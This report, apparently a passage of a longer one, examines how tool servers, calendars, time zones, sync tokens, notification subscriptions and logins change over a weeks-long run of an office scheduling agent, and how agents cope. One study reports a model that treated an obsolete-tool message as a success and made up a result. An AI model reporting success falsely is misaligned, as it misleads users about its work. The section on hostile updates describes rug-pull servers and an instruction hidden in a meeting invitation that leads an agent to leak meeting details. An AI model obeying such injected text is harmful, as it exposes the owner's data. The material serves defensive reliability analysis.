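This small census can't show how often office tools change. The researchers chose servers from reputable publishers that worked without a login, which excludes most calendars and mailboxes. At least 18 of the 59 tools returned only errors when the study began, so the test calls couldn't have revealed a change in their normal results. The census does show that a server's behaviour can change even when its version stays the same.

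### Why the figures differ

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the registry's version history up to August 2026 and found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their descriptions, packages or web addresses. That is 21% of all 21,643 servers, close to the quarter that changed in Bharti's data, although the two studies covered different periods and counted slightly different changes.

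| Study | What the researchers compared | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whether 1,869 hosted servers worked | 12 weekly tests | Working share fell from 72.7% to 52.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | First and latest versions of 515 packages | No fixed period | 54.6% of the first tools modified or deprecated |
| Bharti | Registry records | 30 days | 11.9% changed |
| Kraishan | Registry entries of 8,900 servers with several versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% changed |
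| Chen and colleagues | Answers from 59 tools on pinned servers | 11 weeks | 7 tools gave different answers |

Kraishan also reports that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers changed "silently", meaning that they kept their names and other identifiers while their descriptions or destinations changed. A better-written description would count, so the figure is weak evidence of how many tools started returning wrong results. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, and neither Kraishan nor Bharti could see whether a tool had gained or lost a parameter.

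For the office's agent, Bharti's 11.9% is the most useful starting point because it covers a fixed group of servers over about the right length of time. But it gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a widely used server, and widely used servers may change more. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studied official example servers and some of the most downloaded servers from other publishers. Its 45 packages had 1,856 stable releases in 21 months, or about two a month each. At that pace, a typical package would have two or three releases by day forty.

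### What changes in a new release

Ameur and colleagues installed 604 of these releases, from 39 packages, and compared each package's tools from one release to the next. Their counts show which kinds of change an agent is likely to encounter.

| Change from one release to the next | Number |
|---|---|
| New tool | 907 |
| Existing tool with a new title or description only | 807 |
| Existing tool with a changed schema, all old calls still valid | 580 |
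| Existing tool with a changed schema, some old calls may fail | 617 |

Only about a fifth of these changes could make an old call fail, although the table leaves out tools that disappeared. Most of the others would produce no error. The official servers changed much less, with 87 changed schemas in 337 comparisons, compared with 1,110 in 228 for other publishers' servers.

Removed and renamed tools are the easiest changes to notice, and even well-known companies make them. On 14 October 2025, GitHub (2025) combined several of its MCP server's tools and reduced the default set that agents receive. It announced more merged tools two weeks later. An agent started on 1 October 2025 would have encountered both changes before day forty.

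Changes to a tool's description are harder to judge. If the new text for "create event" advises checking each guest's availability first, the agent may make eight extra calls or decide not to book the meeting, even though the tool's code hasn't changed. Rewording was among the most common changes Liu and colleagues found, and it lowered agents' scores in their tests.

A tool can also start responding differently to the same call. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared two versions of GitHub's server. If an agent asks version 1.3 to create a repository (a project's store of code) without saying whether it should be private, the server makes it public. Version 1.4, which GitHub published on 17 June 2026, makes it private. The tool's declared interface also changed, so a careful agent could have noticed. In DBHub, a server for working with databases, the interface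 stayed the same, but version 0.22.6 refused a call that version 0.22.2 had allowed to alter a database in read-only mode. The new behaviour is clearly better, but an agent that depended on the old mistake would stop working.

These changes can happen during a run. Suppose an agent writes a request on Monday evening, the publisher updates the server overnight, and the manager approves the request on Tuesday. The new version will then carry out a request that the model wrote for the old one. Kim and Kang reproduced this with a test tool. The model left out the recipient because the tool's description specified a safe default, and the researchers changed the default while the request was waiting. All 12 delayed requests took effect under the new default. Because the researchers arranged the timing, the test doesn't show how common the problem is. It is still a reason to have the agent state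 important choices, such as "private", instead of relying on a default.

### Updates that let a call do more

An update can give an agent powers its owner never considered, even if every old call still works. Version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer, had a tool that accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. A rule that blocks dangerous commands in one shell may not work in another, so an owner who approved the earlier version might not have approved the later one.

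Ameur and colleagues found that 412 of the 580 changes that kept old calls valid also widened what a call could contain. Many of these were harmless, such as a new limit on the number of search results, but at least 76 of the changes added or widened an argument that affects where data goes, what the tool acts on, or how it runs. Most of those came from a few packages, so the study shows that such updates exist but not how often a typical owner will encounter one.

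In the office, the manager has let the agent use "create event" without asking. Suppose the calendar company adds an optional parameter for sending a copy of the event to any address. The agent's Monday calls still work, and its permission still covers the tool, although the manager gave that permission before the tool could send copies. If someone hides an instruction in a meeting invitation, the agent could now send details of the meeting outside the company.

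The agent's software may not ask for approval again when a tool changes. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products that connect agents to MCP servers or check those servers. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked the user to approve a tool again when its schema widened. Microsoft's code editor VS Code, for example, keeps the earlier approval because it identifies a tool by its name.

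Asking for approval after every change would solve this problem, but across the releases in the study it would have meant 2,004 questions about existing tools. The researchers' method asks only when an update might allow something new, which reduces the number to 645. They acknowledge that even this many may lead people to approve requests without reading them. Their method also can't detect a change in a tool's behavior if its schema stays the same.

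### Hostile updates

A hostile update reaches an agent the same way an ordinary one does. The publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, releases a new version under the same name, and the agent starts using it. Security researchers call it a rug pull when a server is harmless until people trust it and then becomes malicious.

Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved to a different web host while keeping their names in the registry, and accepts that most had probably just changed hosting companies. But the registry can't distinguish a move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify people who already use the server. If the office's calendar server moved on 20 October, the agent would send its next request, and possibly its login details, to the new address.

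There is little sign that hostile tools are common. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found no obvious cases of tools hiding instructions to the model, though the scan could have missed disguised ones. Ordinary updates are therefore a much more likely cause of trouble for a typical agent. But an owner who refuses every update would also miss security fixes, such as the one in DBHub.

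### What large companies promise

Most of the servers in these studies are small. The median server in Kraishan's study had one star on GitHub, where users star projects they like. An office is more likely to depend on a large company's calendar and mail service, and large companies usually make some promise about changes.

Microsoft promises at least 24 months' notice before it removes a generally available function from Graph, the interface programs use to reach services such as Outlook mail and calendars. If such a function disappeared on 9 November 2026, the office agent's fortieth day, Microsoft should have announced the removal by November 2024, giving the agent's owner almost two years to learn about it before starting the agent. According to Microsoft's *Versioning*, an older interface, Azure AD Graph, had a three-year deprecation period that ended in June 2023.

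The promise for Graph doesn't automatically extend to the MCP servers and plugins that people build on a company's services. GitHub announced its October 2025 changes when they were already live, and told users who couldn't find a tool that it had "likely been consolidated" or left out of the default set. But under GitHub's *Tool Renaming Guide*, developers who rename a tool keep the old name as an alias, so settings that use the old name still work.

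Version numbers give a weaker assurance that an update is safe. Under semantic versioning, the most common system, an update from 2.4 to 2.5 should be safe, while one from 2.5 to 3.0 may break something. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies and concluded that publishers often violate this system, and that releases that should be safe regularly break other programs. The largest source of breakage was software that a program uses indirectly, through another package, as happened with the error messages in the ProbeID census. The review also found that tools for detecting breaking changes work well when an interface changes, but much less well when only the behaviour does.

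An agent often can't choose which version of a tool it uses. Kim and Kang point out that an ordinary MCP call specifies the tool's name and arguments but not its version. If the calendar company hosts the server, the company chooses the version. The twelve months' notice that Lane praised applies to features of the protocol itself, so it doesn't oblige the company to keep "create event" as it is.

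Notice also helps only if someone reads it. Companies usually write these announcements for developers, and an office manager who set up an agent in an afternoon is unlikely to follow them. A large company's promise makes a tool less likely to disappear by day forty, but it protects much less against a reworded description, a new optional parameter or a different default.

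## How calendars, time zones and logins change

Many changes to calendars and logins follow a known schedule. On 1 October 2026, the office manager could have looked up when the clocks would go back in each city, and a developer could have checked how long a calendar notification lasts. A commercial agent's plugin usually handles these details without the owner seeing them, while people who build their own agents must handle them themselves. In both cases, a mistake can be harmless for weeks and then take effect on a particular day.

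### How a calendar stores a weekly meeting

A calendar usually stores a weekly meeting as one entry, with a rule for repeating it and any exceptions. Google Calendar writes the rule in iCalendar, a standard format for calendar data. According to Nylas, which sells software for connecting to calendars, the line "RRULE:FREQ=WEEKLY" repeats an event every week, lines beginning RDATE add single dates, and lines beginning EXDATE remove them.

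If the London office has a client call every Tuesday at 16:00 and someone moves the 13 October call to 15:00, when the joint meeting takes place, the moved call becomes an exception. It has its own start time and a field that records its original one, so a program can still tell which call in the series it is. According to Google's *Recurring events*, a request for a calendar's events returns the series and its exceptions by default, but not the ordinary dates. A program that doesn't apply the recurrence rule will therefore treat 16:00 as free on all the other Tuesdays. Developers can avoid this with an option that makes Google list every date separately.

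Outlook is harder to read correctly. *How to sync Microsoft Outlook calendar events using the Graph API* (nocal, 2026) describes problems found over weeks of connecting a calendar app to Microsoft Graph. If a program requests a list of events with their exceptions (changed occurrences in a recurring series) included, Graph ignores the part about exceptions and returns no error. The program has to fetch each series individually to get them. Until it does, it can't tell an unchanged series from one whose exceptions are missing.

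An agent with this fault would still see the client call at its usual 16:00 and book the joint meeting over the call's new time. The fault would have been there on day 1, but a trial run would not have revealed it because nobody had moved anything yet.

### The meeting in New York, London and UTC

Google (2011) requires recurring events to have a named time zone, such as "America/New_York". A 10:00 meeting in New York then stays at 10:00 when the clocks change, and the calendar works out the London time for each date.

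The office's agent books one meeting at a time, so it has to get the time right every week. It could go wrong by saving the time in London time or in UTC, the international reference time, which has no summer time. New York is four hours behind UTC until 1 November 2026 and five hours behind after that. London is one hour ahead of UTC until 25 October and matches it after that.

| Tuesday meeting | Correct time in New York | Same moment in UTC | Same moment in London | New York time if the agent books 14:00 UTC | New York time if the agent books 15:00 London |
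|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 13, 20 October | 10:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| 27 October | 10:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 | 10:00 | **11:00** |
| 3, 10 November | 10:00 | 15:00 | 15:00 | **9:00** | 10:00 |

Saving the London time makes the meeting an hour late on 27 October and correct again a week later, so anyone who investigates in November will find nothing wrong. Saving the UTC time causes no error until 3 November, when the meeting becomes an hour early and stays that way until New York's clocks go forward in March.

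An agent can easily end up with a UTC time that nobody chose. According to nocal, Graph returns start and end times in UTC unless the program requests another zone. Copying last week's booking can also carry over an outdated UTC offset. A start time written as "10:00−04:00" means 10:00 at four hours behind UTC, which is 9:00 in New York on 3 November. Outlook also labels New York time "Eastern Standard Time" all year, although the phrase normally refers only to winter time, so a model that took the label literally would be an hour out in October.

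The agent's own schedule has the same weakness. Its Monday run starts at 9:00 in New York, which is 14:00 in London until London's clocks go back on 25 October (day 25). On 26 October it starts at 13:00 London time, and after New York's clocks go back on 1 November (day 32), it starts at 14:00 again. If the scheduler saved the starting time as 13:00 UTC, the run on 2 November starts at 8:00 in New York, and the agenda goes out without anything people added to the shared document between 8:00 and 9:00.

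A test in September would catch neither mistake. From 29 March to 25 October, 10:00 in New York, 14:00 UTC and 15:00 in London are the same moment, so an agent that saved any one of them books the right time. The manager's trial run on 1 October and the first three Monday runs also fall in this period. To find both mistakes before launch, a tester would have to simulate one date in the last week of October and another in November.

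### When governments change the rules

A named time zone gives the right time only if the software has that zone's current rules. Most software gets them from a database published by IANA, which maintains shared internet registries. Governments can change the rules with little warning, and IANA then has to update the database.

British Columbia put its clocks forward for the last time on 8 March 2026 and legally adopted the new time year-round on 9 March. The time zone database release that includes this change came out on 22 April, more than six weeks later, according to IANA's *2026b release of tz code and data available* (2026). The delay did no harm because the old and new rules give the same time until 1 November, when the province's clocks would otherwise have gone back. IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026) records the change as if it happened on that date.

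If the company also had people in Vancouver, they would join the 10:00 New York meeting at 7:00 throughout October. On 3 November they should join at 8:00, but a program with the old rules would still tell them 7:00, an hour early. Alberta has made a similar change that also affects its clocks from 1 November. On 20 September, Morocco stopped changing its clocks. IANA (2026) expected Canada's Northwest Territories to follow Alberta, although the legal steps weren't complete.

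Each new release reaches users in stages. The PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane (2026), in *pgsql*, added the Alberta and Morocco changes to PostgreSQL, including older versions back to 14. A company that relies on PostgreSQL's copy of the rules gets the changes only when someone installs the update. The calendar service, the attendees' phones and the computer that runs the agent may each have a different copy, so they can show different times for Vancouver without any of them reporting an error. A model that works out the time from memory may use the rules it learned in training, and updating the time zone database won't correct those.

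The United States may also change its rules. According to CBS News' *Daylight saving time 2026 ended today* (2026), a bill to keep summer time all year passed the House in July 2026 but stalled in the Senate, and it expires in early January if the Senate doesn't act. If it became law and New York didn't opt out, New York would be four hours behind London every winter, and the agent's note about a five-hour gap would be wrong for months.

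### Fetching only what has changed

For a weekly job, the agent can read both calendars from scratch every Monday. A program that follows a busy calendar all day normally fetches only the changes. Google's *Synchronize resources efficiently* describes the method:

1. The program reads the whole calendar, page by page. The last page comes with a sync token, a code that marks how far the program has read.
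2. The program saves the events and the token.
3. Next time, it sends the token back. Google returns only the events that people have added, changed or deleted since, with a new token.
4. If Google no longer accepts the token, it returns error 410. The program must erase its copy of the calendar and begin again at step 1.

Google may reject a token because it has expired or because someone has changed who can access the calendar. Graph has a similar system, but its tokens for Outlook events have no fixed lifetime. Microsoft keeps them in a store of limited size and deletes the oldest when the store is full. It may also require a program to start over after maintenance or when it moves a customer's data. All of these faults return an error, and a program that handles the error properly will recover.

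Recovering from a rejected sync token can itself cause data loss. *Sync Token Invalidation Recovery (410 GONE)* (brandonwie.dev, 2026) describes a calendar app whose users lost the notes they had added to events. After Google rejected a token, the app deleted its copy of the calendar, the only place the notes were stored, and downloaded a clean one. An agent that kept its own meeting notes in the same place could lose them the same way.

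Other problems with tokens produce no error. If a program saves the new token before it finishes processing the changes, and then crashes, it will never receive those changes again, as nocal warns. Saving the token last avoids this, but the program may then process some changes twice. Microsoft warns that Graph sometimes reports the same change more than once.

Graph's standard version of this method covers only events between two dates, which the program chooses at the start and Microsoft encodes in the token. The developer Hétault (2025) asked in *How to manage time ranges for delta polling on calendar views* how to move the dates forward, and Microsoft's support staff replied that this requires a new query. If a plugin chose 1 to 31 October, its token could keep working in November but never report a change to a November meeting. A trial run on 1 October would look fine, since all four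 October meetings fall between those dates.

Sometimes the service itself seems to be at fault. Hiro Nakamata reported in *calendarView/delta returns identical event pages indefinitely* (May 2026) that Microsoft Graph had begun sending the same 278 events repeatedly for a few customers of Tempo, a company whose app connects to Outlook. Tempo's software received 3,548 such responses for one user in four hours, each with a new code for fetching the next page. Every response was well formed, but Tempo eventually had to stop reading, and new events no longer appeared in the customer's app. Other users at the same company had no trouble, which points to a problem on Microsoft's side, though nobody has established the cause.

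### Notifications that expire

Suppose the manager also wants the agent to send a corrected agenda if someone moves the meeting after Monday's run. The agent then needs to learn about changes between runs, and Google and Microsoft both offer notifications for this. The program registers a web address, and the calendar service sends a message there whenever something changes. Google's *Get push notifications* explains that the message doesn't include the change, so the program still has to fetch it.

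These registrations expire. Google's last seven days by default, according to Google's *Events*, and don't renew themselves. Microsoft's last at most seven days for Outlook events, or one day if the messages include details of the event. A seven-day registration needs five renewals to last forty days, and a one-day registration needs 39.

Renewing a seven-day registration during each Monday run leaves no margin. The registration lasts 168 hours, but in New York 169 hours pass between 9:00 on 26 October and 9:00 on 2 November because the clocks go back. The registration would expire an hour before the run meant to renew it.

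After an agent's registration for calendar notifications expires, the agent doesn't get an error. The notifications stop, as they would in a week when nobody changed the calendar. Google includes the expiry date in its messages, so a program can renew in time, but its guide doesn't describe any warning when the registration expires. Microsoft sends warnings when a registration needs attention, when it has removed one, or when some notifications may not have arrived. Microsoft's *Reduce missing subscriptions and change notifications* says that a program gets these warnings only if it supplied an address for them when it first registered. Changes that people make while delivery is paused don't produce notifications later, so the program has to check for them.

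The warnings may not always arrive. Yan (2024) describes a case in *Outlook message subscription reveived nothing about lifecycle event "reauthorizationRequired"*. Yan had supplied an address for the warnings, but the registration for a mailbox expired without either of the expected ones. This is one developer's report, and a mistake in the setup could be the cause. A program that renews its registration on its own schedule doesn't depend on the warnings.

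Microsoft has also changed the rules for programs that were already running. It announced that Outlook registrations would end automatically after certain events, and told developers to update their apps to handle this. A program whose developer missed the announcement could stop receiving notifications after an ordinary password reset. The time limit on registrations was previously 4,230 minutes, just under three days, so the six-day renewal timer that works today would have been too slow.

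### How logins lapse

When the manager connects the calendar, the calendar company gives the agent's software two codes, so the agent doesn't normally keep the manager's password. The access token opens the calendar for a short time. The refresh token lasts longer, and the software exchanges it for a new access token whenever the old one expires. The agent can keep working without the manager until the refresh token stops being valid, when a person has to log in again.

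Google and Microsoft set different limits. The table also draws on Nango, a company that sells software for managing logins, and on Google's instructions for administrators.

| Cause | Company | When the refresh token stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Microsoft | After 90 days by default, or 24 hours for apps that run inside a web page |
| Disuse | Google | After six months |
| The developer has left the app in "Testing" mode | Google | Usually after 7 days |
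| One account has more than 100 refresh tokens for the same app | Google | Immediately for the oldest, without warning |
| The user changes the password | Google | Immediately, if the token also covers Gmail |
| The user changes the password | Microsoft | Immediately for some apps, but not for server programs that have their own secret key |
| An administrator restricts access to a service | Google | Immediately for apps the administrator hasn't marked as trusted |
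| An administrator cancels all of a user's tokens | Microsoft | Immediately |

People who build their own agents can easily miss the seven-day limit. An agent connected on 1 October would pass its trial, work on Monday 5 October and fail on Monday 12 October. Microsoft's 90-day limit could cause a failure much later. Each time the software uses a refresh token, Microsoft issues a new one but leaves the old one valid. If the software never saves the new token, it will run normally past day forty and lose access at the end of December.

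The office's agent sends email as well as reading calendars, so with Google a routine password change could stop it. With Microsoft, a server program's token stays valid if an administrator resets the password through the Azure portal, but is canceled if the reset is done through the Entra admin center. The manager is unlikely to know which site the IT department uses.

A lapsed login is at least easy to detect, because the software gets an error the next time it tries to use the token. Google labels this error "invalid_grant". In *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016), Google tightened its policy and told developers to prepare for more of these errors. An agent that waits for notifications may not get the error until its next scheduled run.

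Running the agent on a service account removes some of these risks. Google's limit of 100 tokens doesn't apply to service accounts, and they don't depend on one employee's password. Google also advises developers not to use a person's login to run long jobs on a server. Some companies make employees log in to Google's cloud services again every 1 to 24 hours, and an unattended program can't do that.

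### What people change

People also reorganise their calendars without considering which programs depend on them. Suppose that by late October the London office is tired of waiting for Monday's booking and creates its own weekly series for the joint meeting. The agent may adapt if it checks for an existing meeting before booking, but if it only follows its instructions, it will book a second meeting for everyone at the same time.

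An agent that adapts by saving the identifier of London's series can go wrong again a week later if someone moves the meeting to Wednesdays from 4 November onward. Google's documented way to change all later dates is to end the old series and create a new one. An agent that looks up the old identifier finds a series that ended in October and may conclude that the meetings are over. Moving a single date is safer because the moved meeting stays in the original series.

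The list of attendees also goes out of date. If one of the eight people leaves the company and a replacement joins, the agent may keep emailing the person who left. The mail service might return an error message, but it usually arrives as an ordinary email after the run has finished. The agent gets no notice that the replacement should be on the list. Reading the guest list from the calendar each week works better than using a saved one, provided somebody keeps the calendar up to date.

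An agent that looks up a calendar by name won't find it after someone renames it. Google also gives each calendar an identifier that stays the same when the name changes, so the agent can use that instead. But if an office switches to a new calendar, an agent using the old identifier will keep reading the abandoned calendar without an error and wrongly conclude that the office is free.

A change in calendar sharing may not cause an error. If London stops sharing its calendar altogether, the agent's request should fail. If London shares only the times when people are busy, the request still succeeds. The agent can then avoid a clash, but it can't tell whether a block at 15:00 is the joint meeting. The same change may also invalidate a sync token, so a program that fetches only updates might get an error, while one that reads the whole calendar gets less detail and no warning.

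Access can also be narrower than the manager expects. According to Microsoft, an agent that uses the manager's Outlook login can receive notifications about the manager's own calendar but not about a colleague's or a shared one. For those, an administrator has to give the app a broader permission. If the administrator later withdraws that permission and the agent's registration for notifications expires, the agent can't register again until the permission is restored. On Monday the agent might still read New York's calendar and send an agenda, with no sign that London's changes have stopped arriving.

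## How agents cope when a tool's interface changes

Experiments mostly support the view that agents can adapt to renamed parameters. For example, if a calendar company renames a required parameter of its "create event" tool from "attendees" to "guests", an office's agent can read the new name at the start of its next run and use it, whereas a fixed script would fail.

Agents do worse when a company adds similar tools or rewords a tool's description, because they can then make a call that is valid but wrong.

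### Why reading the new description isn't enough

A tool's published schema may be wrong. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) found that some schemas in StableToolBench, a collection of tools for testing agents, didn't match what the services required. As a result, a model could choose the right tool, follow the schema and still get an error.

The model may also never see the renamed tool, even if it could easily have understood the new name. Some agents have so many tools that a smaller program first picks a shortlist for the model. *TabAgent* (2026) tested one such program, which relied partly on each tool's history of use. When the researchers replaced words in the tools' names with synonyms, the program lost that history, and its accuracy score fell from 0.79 to 0.36. Attaching the old history to the new names restored almost all of the lost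 accuracy.

### The MCPEvol-Bench experiment

Liu and colleagues found in a survey that over half of the tools in early server versions later changed or disappeared. They also tested how agents handle such changes. They collected 123 MCP servers with 1,272 tools and wrote 201 tasks for them. A typical task gave the agent about 26 tools and required four or five calls.

The team then had Claude Opus 4.5 act as the servers' developer. In each round, it made one kind of change to a server's code, such as adding a tool, removing a parameter or rewording a description. The team told it to preserve what the server could already do, and another model wrote tests to check that the changed tools worked. Twelve models attempted the tasks on the original servers and again after three and five rounds of changes. A separate model scored how well they completed each task, from 1 to 10.

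| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

Nine of the twelve models scored lower after five rounds than at the start. The weakest models barely changed, probably because they failed most tasks on the original servers too. GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 started with almost equal scores, but the first two lost nearly three times as much as Opus, a difference that testing only on the original servers would not have revealed.

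The researchers classified the mistakes of these three models. Planning errors, such as skipping a necessary step or stopping too early, and reasoning errors, such as misreading a tool's output, each rose by about 35%. Invalid calls and poor tool choices didn't increase significantly. The models could still operate the changed tools but were worse at using them to finish the job.

Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 points on average, and rewording a tool's description lowered it by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by 0.13, and removing parameters slightly raised it. These are rough estimates, because the team divided the effect evenly among the changes when a server had several. The removals were also mild, since the developer model moved a deleted tool's essential functions into another tool. Removing a tool without replacing its functions, such as "create event" in a calendar service,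 would do far more damage.

The experiment is a limited guide to how an agent would cope with a changed tool on day forty, because the agents started each task fresh, with no experience of the original servers. Old habits therefore can't explain the lower scores, and the changed servers seem to have been harder to use even for a newcomer. The researchers also kept only tasks that agents could solve on the original servers, which may have favoured those servers. They excluded servers that needed a private access key, which rules out most office calendars and mailboxes.

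### How a helpful description lost some of the trains

In one task, a user planning a business trip from Beijing to Shanghai asked for the high-speed trains available on Wednesday morning. The agent had to add them to a travel list in work.md.

On the original server, "get-tickets" accepted either the name of a departure point or a station code. The agent gave it the two city names, received a list of all the trains between the cities and earned a perfect score.

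The changed server had a new option for filtering by price, and its description now referred to another tool for looking up station codes. Calling "get-tickets" with the city names would still have worked. But the agent looked up the codes first, got one station for each city (VNP and SHH), and searched only for trains between those two stations. The search missed trains that used the cities' other stations, and the agent's score fell to 5.

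Every call was valid, so neither an error handler nor a check on the call's format would have caught the mistake. The office could have the same problem if a new description for "list events" suggested looking up a person's main calendar first. The agent might follow the suggestion and miss a client call saved in a team calendar.

### Real versions, and what memory adds

A model had invented the interface changes in the main experiment, so Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on 50 older versions of real servers. GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on the older versions than on the current ones, Sonnet 4.6 scored 11.7% lower, and Opus 4.6 scored 4.1% lower. These losses are close to those in the main experiment. They show that real differences between versions affect agents' performance, but since the agents were moved to older versions rather than newer ones, they don't show that updates generally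 make a server harder to use.

The team then tried three additions to GPT-5.4 on the servers with five rounds of changes. Its score rose from 6.24 to 6.60 when it reviewed its own attempts (reflection), to 6.52 when it planned first, and to 6.71 when it had a memory of how it had done earlier tasks. Memory therefore recovered about half of the point that GPT-5.4 had lost. The paper reports these gains only for the changed servers, so the additions may make the agent better at tasks in general. An agent with memory can also keep using a procedure that no longer works.

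### Finding the current tool in a large catalogue

A company with many departments may offer an agent hundreds of tools, and each department may change its own at any time. In *Δτ-Bench*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated this with services in 42 subject areas and six successive versions of their tools. Between versions, they renamed some tools, split some into several, and merged others. The old tool sometimes stayed available beside its replacement and sometimes disappeared. The researchers also made some tool descriptions incomplete or out of date.

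GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks, 42.3%, when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. Without Codex it completed only 31.7%, so the harness made a difference of more than ten percentage points. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 41.7%, Claude Sonnet 5 30.0% and Kimi K3 28.3%. A task counted as a success if the agent made all the necessary changes to the database, even if it also made others, so an agent that booked the office's meeting twice could have passed.

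These low scores don't measure the effect of change alone, since the catalogue was large and the agent had to ask a simulated user for some details. In a further experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded more often and took fewer unnecessary steps when the researchers gave it only the relevant tools from the current version. Telling it the correct order of the tools as well brought no further improvement. The model's main difficulties were identifying current, efficient tools among unavailable or overlapping ones, and using them correctly.

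This might happen at the office if the calendar company split "create event" into one tool that creates a draft and another that invites the guests. The agent would get no error if it called only the first. The manager would find the meeting in the New York calendar, but the guests in London would never receive an invitation.

Qiao and colleagues also built STEWARD, a program that updates an agent's saved procedures as tools change and gives the agent suitable tools during a task. With STEWARD, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 completed an average of 39.0% of tasks across the six versions, compared with 36.4% for the best of four existing methods for learning procedures.

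### Checking a call before it goes out

A developer can add a repair layer, which checks each call against the current schema and asks the model to fix any mistakes. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested a simple version that needs no extra training. If the model still wrote "attendees" after the calendar's change to "guests", the repair would go like this:

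1. The model writes a call to "create event" with a list of "attendees".
2. A checking program, the validator, compares the call with the current schema. It reports that the required field "guests" is missing.
3. The model receives the task, the current definition of the tool, the faulty call and the validator's report.
4. The model writes the call again, this time with "guests".

If the first call doesn't name a tool, the model starts by choosing one from the list. The layer does nothing when the validator finds no fault.

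The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. On 300 requests taken from conversations, changed interfaces caused 22 failures in tasks the model had previously done right, and the layer repaired 19 of them. On 200 requests from a second benchmark, it repaired 33 of 45. Overall accuracy on the changed interfaces rose from 72% to 81% in the first test and from 58% to 81% in the second. Retrying alone raised it to only 73% and 61%, so the model needed information about what was wrong. The repairs broke no calls that had been correct.

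The validator could detect 20 of the 22 failures in the first test and all 45 in the second, but the researchers had deliberately chosen changes that kept each tool's meaning the same. If a company changes a default, as GitHub did when it made new repositories private, the old call still matches the schema and the validator cannot detect the problem. The validator is also worse at catching a model's ordinary mistakes. Among all the wrong calls on changed interfaces, including those in tasks the model had failed before the change, it missed 22 of 85 in the first test and 11 of 84 in the second.

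How much the layer helps also depends on the model. Llama 4 Scout often left out the tool's name, and the layer repaired only 1 of its 11 failures in the second test. The changes lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only from 86.5% to 84%, so there was little to repair. Many services also return an error that names the missing field, so an agent that reads the error and tries again may get much of the same benefit without the layer.

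### Which changes do the most damage

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. Renaming or reordering parameters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and adding outdated examples or marketing language to the descriptions lowered it by 1.3. Adding a single tool with a similar description lowered it by 4.7 points, almost as much as all the changes did together.

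Another experiment seems to contradict this. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) found that rewriting a tool's description hurt the model Hunyuan-3-High about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The results probably differ because the new descriptions in *AgentPerturb* were false, whereas those in the other study were still accurate. A model can easily ignore marketing language, but a false description misleads it about what the tool does without causing an error.

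An owner should therefore worry less about new names than about new tools that resemble old ones and descriptions that change what a tool seems to do. If the agent's software allows it, the owner can limit the agent to a fixed list of the tools its job needs. Then if the calendar company adds "create smart event", the model won't see it. But someone has to update the list when the company replaces a tool the agent needs.

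### Models trained on fixed tools

A model may also read the current description and still act on what it learned in training. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to look up places and do calculations with a fixed set of tools. They trained one copy to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and another by trial and error with rewards for correct answers (reinforcement learning), then changed the tools.

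One test kept a familiar tool's name but rewrote its description to forbid using it. The copy of the model trained on examples often called the tool anyway, and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower than with the original tools. The copy trained with rewards followed descriptions more closely and lost less accuracy. It also switched tools when a service returned a message that the old one was obsolete and named another. The copy trained on examples tended to treat that message as a success and make up a result.

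Both copies did badly when the order of steps changed. They had learned to call tool A before tool B, and they often kept to that order even though the new documentation required B first. In the office, the same problem could arise if a calendar started requiring the agent to reserve a room before creating an event. The agent might use both tools' new schemas correctly and still call them in the wrong order.

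The researchers reduced these problems by adding mistakes and changes to the worked examples: renamed tools, services that redirect the agent, and errors with no solution. After this training, the forbidden tool lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of about 50. The model also learned to give up when a necessary tool had failed permanently, doing so in 99.6% of those cases, compared with 0.2% before.

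More practice with the same tools can make a model depend more on their names. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on familiar tools by 9.6 points, but also increased the accuracy it lost when the tools changed, from 29.8 to 32.7 points. The newer Qwen3.5-4B lost only 10.2 points before this training and 8.4 after it. Large commercial models were probably trained on many more tools, so they should depend less on specific names. These experiments show how a model can fail to adapt, but they don't measure how often commercial agents do.

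### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some agents write a program to connect two services and then run it every week. This saves model calls, but like any script, the program can break when a service changes. The agent then has to repair its own code and decide whether the repair works.

Suppose the calendar starts returning times in UTC instead of New York time, and the agent repairs its program by subtracting four hours. It tests the repair on a meeting on 20 October, gets the correct time, 10:00, and starts running the program again. After New York's clocks go back, the program lists a 10:00 meeting as 11:00 in the agenda. A test with a date after the clock change would have revealed the mistake.

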